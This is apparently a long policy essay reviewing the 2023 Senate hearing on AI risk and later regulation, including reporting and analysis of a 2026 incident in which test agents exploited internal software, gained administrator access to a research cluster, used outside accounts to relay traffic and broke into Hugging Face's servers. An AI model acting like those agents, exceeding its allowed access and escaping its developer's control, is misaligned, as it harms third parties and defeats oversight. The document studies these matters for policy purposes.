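Whether Russell's rule would have stopped OpenAI's agents in time depends on the meaning of "other computers". The agents first reached the internet by exploiting software on OpenAI's own network. If that counts as breaking into another computer, the company would have had to stop them in late May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's servers. If only other people's computers count, the condition was met on 13 May, but OpenAI didn't respond to the probing at the time. Russell's written rule requires a provider to act on what it detects but doesn't require it to monitor, so a law based on the rule would need to add that duty.

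It would also have to allow for authorised versions of the forbidden behaviour. OpenAI's test asked the models to break into software, and developers often let one agent hand work to others, which can look much like self-replication. The company could record in advance which computers a system may attack and how many copies may run, and stop the system if it exceeds either limit.

Deciding what to switch off is harder. Russell's wording covers all copies of a system, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Read strictly, the rule might have forced OpenAI to withdraw Sol from customers because copies with weaker safeguards had misbehaved in a test. OpenAI reported that the incident didn't affect the availability of its products. It would have been reasonable to stop every copy running with reduced safeguards and require OpenAI to show quickly that the normal safeguards prevented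 the same behaviour.

By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company still stopped them, but this shows why a kill switch shouldn't depend on computers that the agents might control. Stopping a model also doesn't remove what it has left elsewhere. The agents had used one outside account to relay their traffic and another to store data, so OpenAI had to notify the services' owners.

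The threat of recall would have had much less effect in this case. The model mainly responsible was internal and had never been on the market, so OpenAI had no sales of it to lose. Russell designed his incentive for products, but a company may run its most capable model internally for months before selling it, if it ever does. The kill switch matters more for models used this way.

### Duties to report and powers to recall

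American law still requires little reporting of AI incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI's agents did that. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to recall dangerous systems, as Russell proposed.

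Blumenthal's comparison with aviation also suggests that a public body should investigate AI incidents. After a plane crash, a federal board independent of the airline and the manufacturer decides what to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the six days before OpenAI's own alarm. The 91-page outside review was serious, but a public investigator would probably have wanted to start with why nobody acted in May.

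The European Union has gone much further. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). This is the closest existing power to Russell's involuntary recall. The main difference is that the Commission decides case by case whether a recall is necessary, while Russell wanted a breach to trigger one automatically.

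A company whose safeguards are inadequate can also be fined €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On the invented figures above, the fine would cost the company about a seventeenth as much as a six-month recall. Russell's first rule now has a European counterpart too, in transparency rules that also took effect in August. They require a chatbot to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

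The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents can't fix that unless companies must also monitor their agents.

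European law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Hennis (2026) raised this doubt in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, although he writes for a firm that sells training in AI compliance and is not an authority on the law. If he is right, the exemption covers the period in which the worst of the 2026 incidents occurred.

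The closest equivalent to Russell's list of forbidden behaviour is an EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It bars companies from selling or operating AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide sales, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Blumenthal raised this abuse at the hearing, describing a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that a group had adapted for the purpose.

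An app built to undress people in photos is easy to ban, because it breaks the rule whenever it works as intended. A general image generator that produces such a picture once in ten million requests presents the same difficulty as the chatbot with a thousand breaches a day. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

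## The proposal for a federal agency and international laboratories

Someone would have to run the testing, recalls and incident reporting that the witnesses asked for. Blumenthal came to the hearing already convinced that a new regulatory agency should do this work. He also wanted the agency to invest in countermeasures against AI systems that escape control. He cared little what Congress called it, as long as it had real enforcement power and enough money.

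### Three views of an agency

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Russell told Hawley that an overall regulator was unavoidable because AI would end up producing most of America's economic output. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because most of the economy already depends on computers and the country has no agency for computers. Dozens of regulators oversee what people do with them, and the Food and Drug Administration can already judge an AI system that reads X-rays. A better argument for an agency is that a general-purpose model has no single use, so no existing regulator is responsible for the model itself.

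Bengio wanted an agency because legislators can't foresee which rules they will need in one to three years, and an agency could change the rules without waiting for a new law. He accepted that ten agencies, each regulating AI in its own field, might be useful, but he wanted a single agency to represent the United States in talks with other countries.

His model for flexible rules was Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which set broad objectives and left the details to regulations. The Canadian government introduced it in June 2022, and it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

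Bengio's written statement also has the most detailed licensing plan. Companies and individuals would need a licence to work with highly capable systems. Developers would register any advanced system trained with more than a set amount of compute and document their safety analysis before training, before release and afterwards. Criminal law would back the bans on dangerous systems. Bengio wanted closer scrutiny than medicines, transport or nuclear power receive.

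Russell supported licensing in a single phrase, and Amodei didn't ask for it at the hearing. Amodei wanted a testing regime for individual models, whereas licensing applies to companies. A regulator could withdraw a licence from a company that had hidden an accident, even if all its models had passed their tests.

Amodei was content with either a new agency or an existing one, provided it came quickly.

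### Delay, capture and the right to sue

A new agency can take years to set up and write rules. At the subcommittee's first AI hearing in May 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM had preferred to rely on existing regulators, partly to avoid slowing down action on present risks. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau opened a year later and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. On the same schedule, rules under a law passed on the day of the July hearing would have taken effect in January 2027, six months after the end of the period that most worried Amodei. Extending an existing agency's powers would avoid the year of setup, but writing the rules would still take years.

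Blumenthal was more worried that the industry would capture its regulator, and he called this agency "too important" to let that happen. The risk is greater in AI than in most industries because few people understand frontier models, and most of those who do work for the companies that build them. Licensing adds to the risk because an established company can press for conditions that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency in May, which made some critics suspicious of the idea.

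Blumenthal proposed a private right of action, which would let citizens sue a company themselves instead of waiting for the government to act. The witnesses nodded when he asked for their support. Hawley said that rights "don't mean anything" if people can't enforce them in court. The two senators had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, but the bill expired at the end of that Congress.

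Russell complained that companies ignored the federal Do Not Call list, and estimated that they committed hundreds of billions of crimes a year, possibly a trillion, by making automated calls to people on it. That number was much too high. YouMail, a company that blocks such calls, counted about 50 billion automated calls of all kinds in the United States in 2022. But Russell was right that enforcement was weak, even though people have been able to sue over illegal automated calls since 1991, generally for $500 a call. The calls continue because the callers are hard to trace and often abroad. A large AI developer is easy to find, so the right to sue would work better against OpenAI than against a scammer who uses its model.

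Lawsuits also come late, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people must have suffered a concrete harm to claim damages in federal court, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. A woman whose chatbot leaked her medical history could probably meet that standard, but someone who feared that a company was about to release a dangerous model could not. Private suits would therefore be a useful check on a captured agency in matters such as privacy and fraud, but a poor one in the disasters that the agency would mainly exist to prevent.

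Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a federal AI agency and a licensing system in September 2023, but Congress had created neither by late 2026.

### Bengio's international plan

Bengio thought national rules would not be enough, because someone whom American law prevented from building a dangerous system could build it elsewhere, and neither computer viruses nor biological ones stop at borders. His plan had three parts, with different partners for each:

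| Part of the plan | Who would take part | How open it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | All countries, with China the first to approach | A public treaty and a UN agency |
| Safety research | Researchers around the world | Open |
| Countermeasures | Allies, starting with the Five Eyes or the G7 | Partly classified |

The UN agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would set minimum standards for access to AI systems, cybersecurity, safety and fairness. National regulators would enforce them, and governments would use trade barriers to pressure countries that stayed out. That pressure could work on a country that wants to export AI products, but it would affect a large country that builds AI for its own use much less. The two most important countries, the United States and China, are also the hardest to shut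 out of world trade.

Bengio suggested the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a basis for the wider rules. China would probably resist a treaty that tied AI safety to human rights. Bengio seems to have anticipated this, since he wrote that the threat of rogue AI, at least, justified a worldwide treaty regardless of cultural differences.

Bengio wanted allies in the Five Eyes or the G7 to set up several highly secure laboratories under joint oversight, and to bring together specialists in AI, national security, and biological and chemical weapons. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. The G7 adds France, Germany, Italy and Japan but leaves out Australia and New Zealand. Bengio thought that either group would include most of the expertise. He wanted the laboratories to be non-profit so that making money would not compete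 with the aim of "defending humanity against a potential rogue AI". They would share some of their results only with trusted partners.

He wanted several laboratories partly because nobody yet knew how to build the defences. If five hypothetical laboratories each try a different approach with a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. But more laboratories also give thieves more targets. If each laboratory also has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10 percent. Several laboratories are the better choice if researchers are very unsure what will work, but the argument for them weakens once one approach looks clearly best.

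His other reason was that one of the governments might stop being democratic, and he didn't want such a country to be the only one with power over a superhuman AI. If one partner became a "bad actor", the others would still be there. This was a bold thing to tell American senators, because the United States had by far the most chips and leading companies of any partner. A laboratory in Canada or Britain that depended on American chips might be unable to resist an American government that had turned against its allies. The other countries would need their own computing power to provide the protection Bengio wanted.

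Bengio asked for at least as much money for safety in general as the world was investing in making AI more capable. Russell put that investment at $10 billion a month, so Bengio's request came to at least $120 billion a year. At that rate, about two years of safety spending would match the cost of the entire Apollo programme, which was roughly $260 billion in 2020 dollars.

### The factor of 100

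Bengio's estimate that good regulation could make a rogue AI 100 times less likely isn't in his written statement. It is best read as an expert's guess about how much ideal rules could achieve.

He gave the senators no starting probability, but earlier that month he had told Australia's ABC that he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 20 percent. If all of that risk came from rogue AI, a hundredfold cut would leave 0.2 percent, or one chance in 500. Few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing, which is one reason to want countermeasures as well.

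Bengio's own reason was that some people would ignore the rules, and this limits the figure more than he acknowledged. Suppose regulation cuts the risk a hundredfold among people who obey it, but a tenth of the original risk comes from people who don't. An initial risk of 100 units would fall to 10.9, with 0.9 from those who obey and 10 from those who don't. That is about a ninefold cut. For the total to fall a hundredfold, people who ignore the rules could account for no more than 1 percent of the original risk, even if the rules eliminated the risk from everyone else.

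That might have been plausible in 2023, but it is much less plausible now because Chinese companies publish capable models. The estimate therefore depends on the international part of his plan. If China stays outside the rules, American regulation might still be very worthwhile, but it can't come close to a factor of 100.

### The danger in defensive research

Bengio expected AI to help build the countermeasures, and he warned that researchers must do this carefully "so that we don't create the problem that we're trying to solve". He didn't elaborate, but a system that can find flaws in a hospital's software to repair them can also find them for an attacker. Similarly, a laboratory testing whether its defences would stop a rogue AI needs a system that behaves like one.

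In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. More recently, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills for safety reasons. Both cases suggest that a laboratory's security matters at least as much as its good intentions, though neither shows that countries should give up defensive research.

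Secrecy could also lead to an arms race. If the Five Eyes ran classified laboratories with AI systems that were expert at hacking, China might reasonably suspect that they were building weapons and respond with its own. Bengio hoped that joint oversight would reduce this risk, but oversight by America's allies would do little to reassure China.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal with about $30 million, to work on the technical side of the problem. It is developing what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own, and so no reason to resist being switched off. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's planned action will cause harm, and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

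It would be hard to keep a Scientist AI from being turned into an agent. Bengio had told the Senate how easily AutoGPT did this with a chatbot. Someone with a copy of a very capable Scientist AI could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some aim and then carry out the answers, so the design would protect people more from accidents than from someone who stole the system.

LawZero, a non-profit with a single mission, is also the closest thing to one of the laboratories Bengio proposed. But it is one organisation without a mandate from several governments, and its starting budget equalled a little over two hours of spending on AGI at the rate Russell described in 2023.

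### Whether rivals could check on each other

Countries are unlikely to accept limits on AI unless they can tell whether their rivals are complying. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. The IAEA does better because nuclear bombs need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. Large AI models need many advanced chips, which inspectors could count.

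An inspector can't learn what chips are being used for just by counting them. In a 2023 paper that Bengio cited in his written statement, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally store a record of the weights it was training, and inspectors would compare a sample of these records with the developer's account of its work. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre were working on a secret model, checking 30 at random would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one chip in a hundred were involved, inspectors would have to check about 300 for a similar chance.

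Chip inspections can't find undeclared chips. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s and missed its secret nuclear programme because they checked only the sites that Iraq had declared. A country that makes its own chips could hide some in the same way, and American export controls have given China another reason to make its own. Inspections are also of little use against small models, new algorithms or the misuse of existing models. They could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs, but such a limit is only a small part of the treaty Bengio described.

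### China in 2023 and since

Blumenthal asked the witnesses which countries were closest to the United States in AI. Russell named Britain first, for its basic research and for Google DeepMind in London. He considered only one other country, China, comparable.

He thought China was strongest at surveillance. He had recently sat on a panel in Tianjin at an event for the country's top 50 AI start-ups, and about 40 of them had state security as their main customer. They were extremely good at recognising people by voice, face or gait. In areas such as reasoning and planning, he thought China was "not really that close". He said the government was ruining a pretty good academic sector by setting publication targets, and that scientists lacked the freedom to think hard about the most important problems. Blumenthal remarked that this lack of freedom made it hard to build a superhuman thinking machine.

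Russell was right that China was behind, and it still is, but he underestimated its ability to produce new ideas. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI first released o1. DeepSeek also published its training method, which researchers outside China soon adopted. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are correct, some copying continued, but "copycat" no longer describes the whole industry. Reasoning was one of the areas where China caught up fastest. Britain has since mattered more for testing frontier models than for building rivals to the American ones.

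Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought that America was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. This complicates any agreement, because both sides now have a reason to keep racing. A country might accept limits on everyone if it were far behind, or far enough ahead to feel secure under them.

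### Summits and institutes

Governments began meeting on AI safety soon after the hearing. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned the scientific report that Bengio leads. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety policies for their frontier models.

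The consensus then weakened, and no summit produced binding rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The titles of the meetings also changed, from "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026.

Scientists got further than governments on the content of the rules, though they could not commit their governments to anything. In Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, Russell and leading Chinese researchers agreed on a list of things that no AI system should do, including copying itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The list is close to the one Russell had given the Senate, and the agreement shows that Chinese experts share much of the concern.

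National institutes for testing AI formed an international network in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, a group similar to the one Bengio had suggested starting with. The institutes compare test methods and have tested some models together. They don't run joint laboratories for countermeasures, and China isn't a member.

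The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a panel of 40 scientists and a regular global dialogue on AI, but gave neither any power to inspect. An agency like the IAEA looks unlikely while President Trump is in office. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

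### The US–China dialogue of 2026

Trump's government did begin talking to China directly. The two countries held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi's visit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

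Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, so the United States had one official speaking for it without creating the agency Bengio proposed. However, the Treasury has no particular expertise in testing AI.

The governments' September announcement of the channel gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. Experts disagreed about which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack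 on Hugging Face would have fit Triolo's description, but it may not have caused the kind of harm Chan had in mind.

Triolo also said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States had no federal law requiring this, so if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in the weeks before OpenAI disclosed their activity, the US government might have had nothing to tell the Chinese government.

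Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned nuclear weapons. But according to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. The Chinese state news agency's account, also in Rediff, was vaguer, saying that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

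Testing is the more promising subject for the 2023 proposals. Bessent said in a speech before the summit that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. Bengio's common safety rules would need something like this exchange, because two countries can't enforce the same limit if they measure it differently. Each side will probably hold back its best tests, though, since a rival that sees a test for dangerous hacking skills also learns which skills the other side can detect.

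## How the senators received the warnings

Most of the witnesses' proposals needed an act of Congress, so their prospects depended heavily on how the senators judged the warnings behind them. Of the five senators present, only Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn spoke. All four wanted to regulate AI, but they worried about quite different things.

### What they asked about

A count of their questions makes the differences easier to see. The table below treats a senator's run of questions on one subject as a single line of questioning, however many follow-ups it contained or witnesses answered it. It leaves out opening statements, rhetorical questions and Blumenthal's final invitation for closing thoughts. By this method, the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript contains 20 lines of questioning:

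| Subject | Blumenthal | Hawley | Klobuchar | Blackburn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and enforcement | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Elections, scams and impersonation | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Data, privacy and creative work | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Corporate power and labour | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| China and chips | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Open models | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
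| Total | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 20 |

Some of this sorting is debatable. Blumenthal's question about AutoGPT is grouped with his question about safety brakes, and counting them separately would make loss of control the subject of three questions out of 21. Counting every question mark would give Hawley much more weight, because he asked many short questions in a row. But on any reasonable count, Blumenthal was the only senator who asked about loss of control, and at least half the questioning concerned things that were already happening.

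No senator asked Amodei to defend his forecast about biological weapons, although he had devoted most of his opening statement to it. None asked how he got from a six-month study to a date two or three years away, or what the experts had disagreed about. Blumenthal came closest near the end of the hearing, when he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers.

The senators also neglected unemployment, although Blumenthal called job losses potentially one of the worst nightmares and Hawley put workers first in his list of priorities. Russell offered in his opening statement to discuss the effects on employment, but no senator asked him to. In his written statement, he expected substantial dislocation in the medium term and wanted more emphasis on the humanities to prepare people for an economy based on personal services. He added that the necessary policies were outside the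 subcommittee's remit, which may be why no senator pursued the subject.

### Blumenthal's case for an agency

Blumenthal began with the public's fears. He said that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept using the word "scary", and that they focused on the image of an out-of-control machine copying itself and perhaps creating diseases. He said the witnesses' written statements had reinforced these nightmares, and he called their accounts of the dangers, including possible human extinction, objective and based on fact.

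He then used the danger to argue for a regulatory agency that would also fund research into countermeasures. The danger alone doesn't establish the need for an agency, since someone who feared extinction might prefer a ban or a treaty. When he asked whether countermeasures were within human reach, Amodei worried about doing the work in time, Bengio said nobody really knew how to do it, and Russell agreed that the problem was unsolved. Those answers support funding research, but they give little reason to expect that an agency would soon have countermeasures to deploy.

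Blumenthal's description of rogue AI also differed from Bengio's. He imagined a system that would "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply. He didn't say why it would do any of this. In Bengio's account, the system causes harm because it is pursuing an incomplete goal that somebody gave it. Blumenthal's version is more vivid but more vulnerable to LeCun's objection that machines have no urge to dominate unless somebody builds it in.

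### The misstated timeline

Blumenthal introduced this scenario by telling the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. None of them had said so. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, Russell had given no date in his opening statement, and Bengio had said human-level AI could be a few years or decades away.

Blumenthal went straight on to viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals, so he had probably made the mistake of applying Amodei's date for biological misuse to Bengio's superhuman machines. Amodei answered first, saying that truly autonomous models were further off than the biological risks, but perhaps not "a whole lot more". Bengio then said that superhuman machines could also take a couple of decades. Blumenthal neither repeated nor withdrew his claim.

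An agency that starts slowly could still be very useful if superhuman AI may be twenty years away, but two years would not be enough time to set one up, let alone for it to write rules. Blumenthal was therefore using a deadline that the agency he proposed could hardly have met.

Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published a press release about the hearing the next day. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* quotes his examples of rogue AI and Bengio's estimate that regulation could cut the risk by a factor of 100, but leaves out the mistaken date and Bengio's correction. It also changes Amodei's answer by mentioning only his request for enforcement money. He had asked for money for measurement as well, and had called that part critical.

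### Hawley on companies and workers

Hawley never mentioned extinction or loss of control. His stated priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and his "true nightmare" was that one, two or three corporations would control AI. He doubted Congress would do anything about it, because he had heard a lot of talk about the same companies and social media but had seen no serious legislation reach the Senate floor.

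After establishing how much Google had invested in Anthropic, Hawley asked Amodei whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening at present and that he couldn't speak for the future. Hawley imagined a company that makes its money from attention using a model that could predict what would hold each user's attention. When Amodei explained that Anthropic trained Claude to avoid misinformation, Hawley asked whether it also told the model not to help massive companies make a profit.

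The question exposes a gap in the testimony, which focused on AI systems that don't do what their makers intend. Hawley was worried about the harm a system could do while working as intended. A model designed to keep people scrolling does what its owner wants, and it could easily pass a test for biological or cyber risks. Amodei could only reply that his company was trying to make its systems ethical. Hawley answered that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology.

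In his second round, Hawley turned to China and Taiwan, and then to the Wall Street Journal's report on the Kenyan contractors who had screened text for ChatGPT. They had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average, though OpenAI said it had believed they earned more than $12. Hawley called this exploitation and asked how common it was. Amodei said that about 75 percent or more of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada, and that all of them earned more than California's minimum wage. He added that Anthropic's constitutional AI method greatly reduced the need for such work.

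Hawley said, "Well, that's good," then argued that Americans should have these jobs. The two aims don't fit together well, because replacing Kenyan moderators with software doesn't create jobs for Americans. Within a few minutes, his complaint had moved from the treatment of foreign workers to the loss of American work, an older argument about trade that none of the witnesses had come to discuss.

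A press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reports his questions about large technology companies, supply chains and offshoring. The two senators' press releases describe the hearing very differently.

### Klobuchar and Blackburn

Klobuchar, who chaired the committee responsible for election law, asked mainly about deception. She described small banks' fear that scammers would imitate a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. When Amodei answered by talking about watermarks and labels, she asked whether they would just let such scams happen. He pointed out that the scams were already illegal and supported stronger protections, but left the details to Congress. Bengio was more specific and said the penalties for counterfeiting people should be at least as high as those for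 counterfeiting money.

Klobuchar also asked why researchers need data from social media companies. Russell said that he had negotiated with a large platform for three years before it backed out. An official at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, told him he was about the tenth person to report the same experience. This suggests that AI companies may not voluntarily open their models to outside researchers either.

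Blackburn, too, compared AI with social media, whose makers had not intended to harm children. She asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. On privacy, he wanted a guarantee that chatbots would completely forget each conversation, which engineers call being "oblivious". Otherwise, if a company shared secrets with a chatbot while asking for help, the next version might reveal them to a competitor who questioned it.

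Blackburn's other subject was Nashville's musicians. When the country singer Martina McBride tried to build a playlist on Spotify, she had to refresh the suggestions 13 times before a song by a woman appeared. Blackburn discussed this together with software that imitates artists' voices. Recommendation systems may need auditing for bias, while voice imitation raises questions about copyright and people's rights over their own voices. Russell said he was no expert on copyright and suggested that the senators invite his colleague Pamela Samuelson. In March 2024, Tennessee passed a law against the unauthorised imitation of voices.

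Hawley later asked whether AI companies should pay people for using their data. Bengio supported payment where an output closely matches a particular work, but said an output often can't be traced to one source because a model combines information from so many. In those cases, artists would need some other way to share in the proceeds.

### Proposals for elections

Blumenthal first asked the witnesses about the 2024 election. Russell was most worried about propaganda tailored to individual voters. He said someone could give a model everything a voter had published online, ask for a campaign designed to sway that voter, and do the same for a million people "before lunch".

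The simplest remedy was labelling, which Amodei thought Congress should require. Unlike a watermark, which software detects, a label has to be visible to the audience. Klobuchar objected that viewers might miss a small notice at the end of a fake video of a candidate, so Russell suggested a big red frame around the whole image. A frame would help with campaigns that obey the law, but Bengio warned that some people would not obey it, especially now that they could run and retune models themselves.

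Russell described a proposal for detecting AI-written text from the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. Developers would keep an encrypted copy of everything their models write. A social network could then check a posted passage against these copies without seeing anyone's private conversations. The check would catch propagandists who posted a model's output unedited, but changing a few words might defeat a simple version of it, and no copy would be stored when someone ran an open-weight model at home.

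Bengio proposed that only people who had proved their identity, ideally in person, should be able to hold social media accounts. He thought platforms would never require this alone, because it would put off new users, but might welcome a rule that bound their competitors too. Such a rule would make it much more expensive to create fake accounts in large numbers. It would also expose dissidents and whistleblowers to anyone who obtained the identity records, and it wouldn't stop a real person from posting a fake video.

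In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed the next month that the existing law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. Klobuchar and Hawley had already introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates. Klobuchar's committee approved it in May 2024, but the full Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

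### Whether the witnesses persuaded anyone

No senator or witness disputed that AI might cause human extinction. This doesn't show that the warning persuaded the senators, because they heard no opposing case. All three witnesses had signed the May statement on extinction, so a senator with doubts would have had to challenge all three without support from a skeptical expert such as LeCun. Six of the subcommittee's eleven members were absent, so we can't infer their views from their silence.

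Blumenthal's views seem to have changed, though probably before the hearing. At the subcommittee's first AI hearing in May, he read Sam Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence back to him, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. By July he was talking about literal extinction. The public statement had come out between the two hearings, and he had read the witnesses' written testimony. But he announced his conclusion about an agency before any of them had spoken, so their answers that afternoon can't have led him to it.

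Nothing Hawley said suggests that the professors changed his mind about which dangers matter most. He still thanked them for a tremendously helpful hearing, asked each for one or two recommendations, and worked with Blumenthal on legislation afterwards. Someone who fears Google and someone who fears rogue AI can both support licences, audits and the right to sue, so they can form a coalition without either persuading the other. But the coalition may not hold when their aims conflict, for instance if only Google can afford a licence required for safety.

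### What the press reported

Most of the news coverage led with biological weapons. The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023) put them in its headline. The Washington Times (2023) opened with Anthropic's warning that AI tools "will fuel" the spread of such weapons, and mentioned only later that Amodei had described a substantial risk. Reporters naturally chose this focus because Amodei had given them a specific danger and a date, but it gave readers a poor idea of what the senators had discussed.

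Reuters went furthest, reporting in Bartz's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* that senators of both parties had expressed alarm and focused on a biological attack. In the transcript, Blumenthal is the only senator who mentions biological dangers, and neither Republican does. Bartz also quoted Blumenthal as saying that "the experts building these systems are warning of human extinction", a sentence that doesn't appear in the printed record. It may come from a prepared text that he didn't follow exactly. But Bartz also understated one danger, writing that Amodei thought AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon. Amodei had said that it could already fill in some of the steps, though unreliably.

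The trade press focused on legislation but made the witnesses sound more united than they were. IAPP's *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions* reported a general consensus among them for a new federal agency, but then quoted Amodei saying he was agnostic about one. It also paraphrased Bengio as saying that AI would "soon" reach human-level intelligence, directly above a quotation in which he said "within a few years or decades".

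The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI* stressed the cooperation between the parties and quoted Blumenthal's phrase "bipartisan unanimity". His full sentence described unanimity only about the need for guidance from the federal government and left open what that guidance should say.

### Praise and criticism

Groups that campaign on catastrophic risk were pleased with the hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risk and selected quotations about global security. Its two quotations from Hawley concern corporate power and whether the Senate would act. It quoted neither Klobuchar nor Blackburn, though it acknowledged that the hearing also covered privacy, misinformation and jobs.

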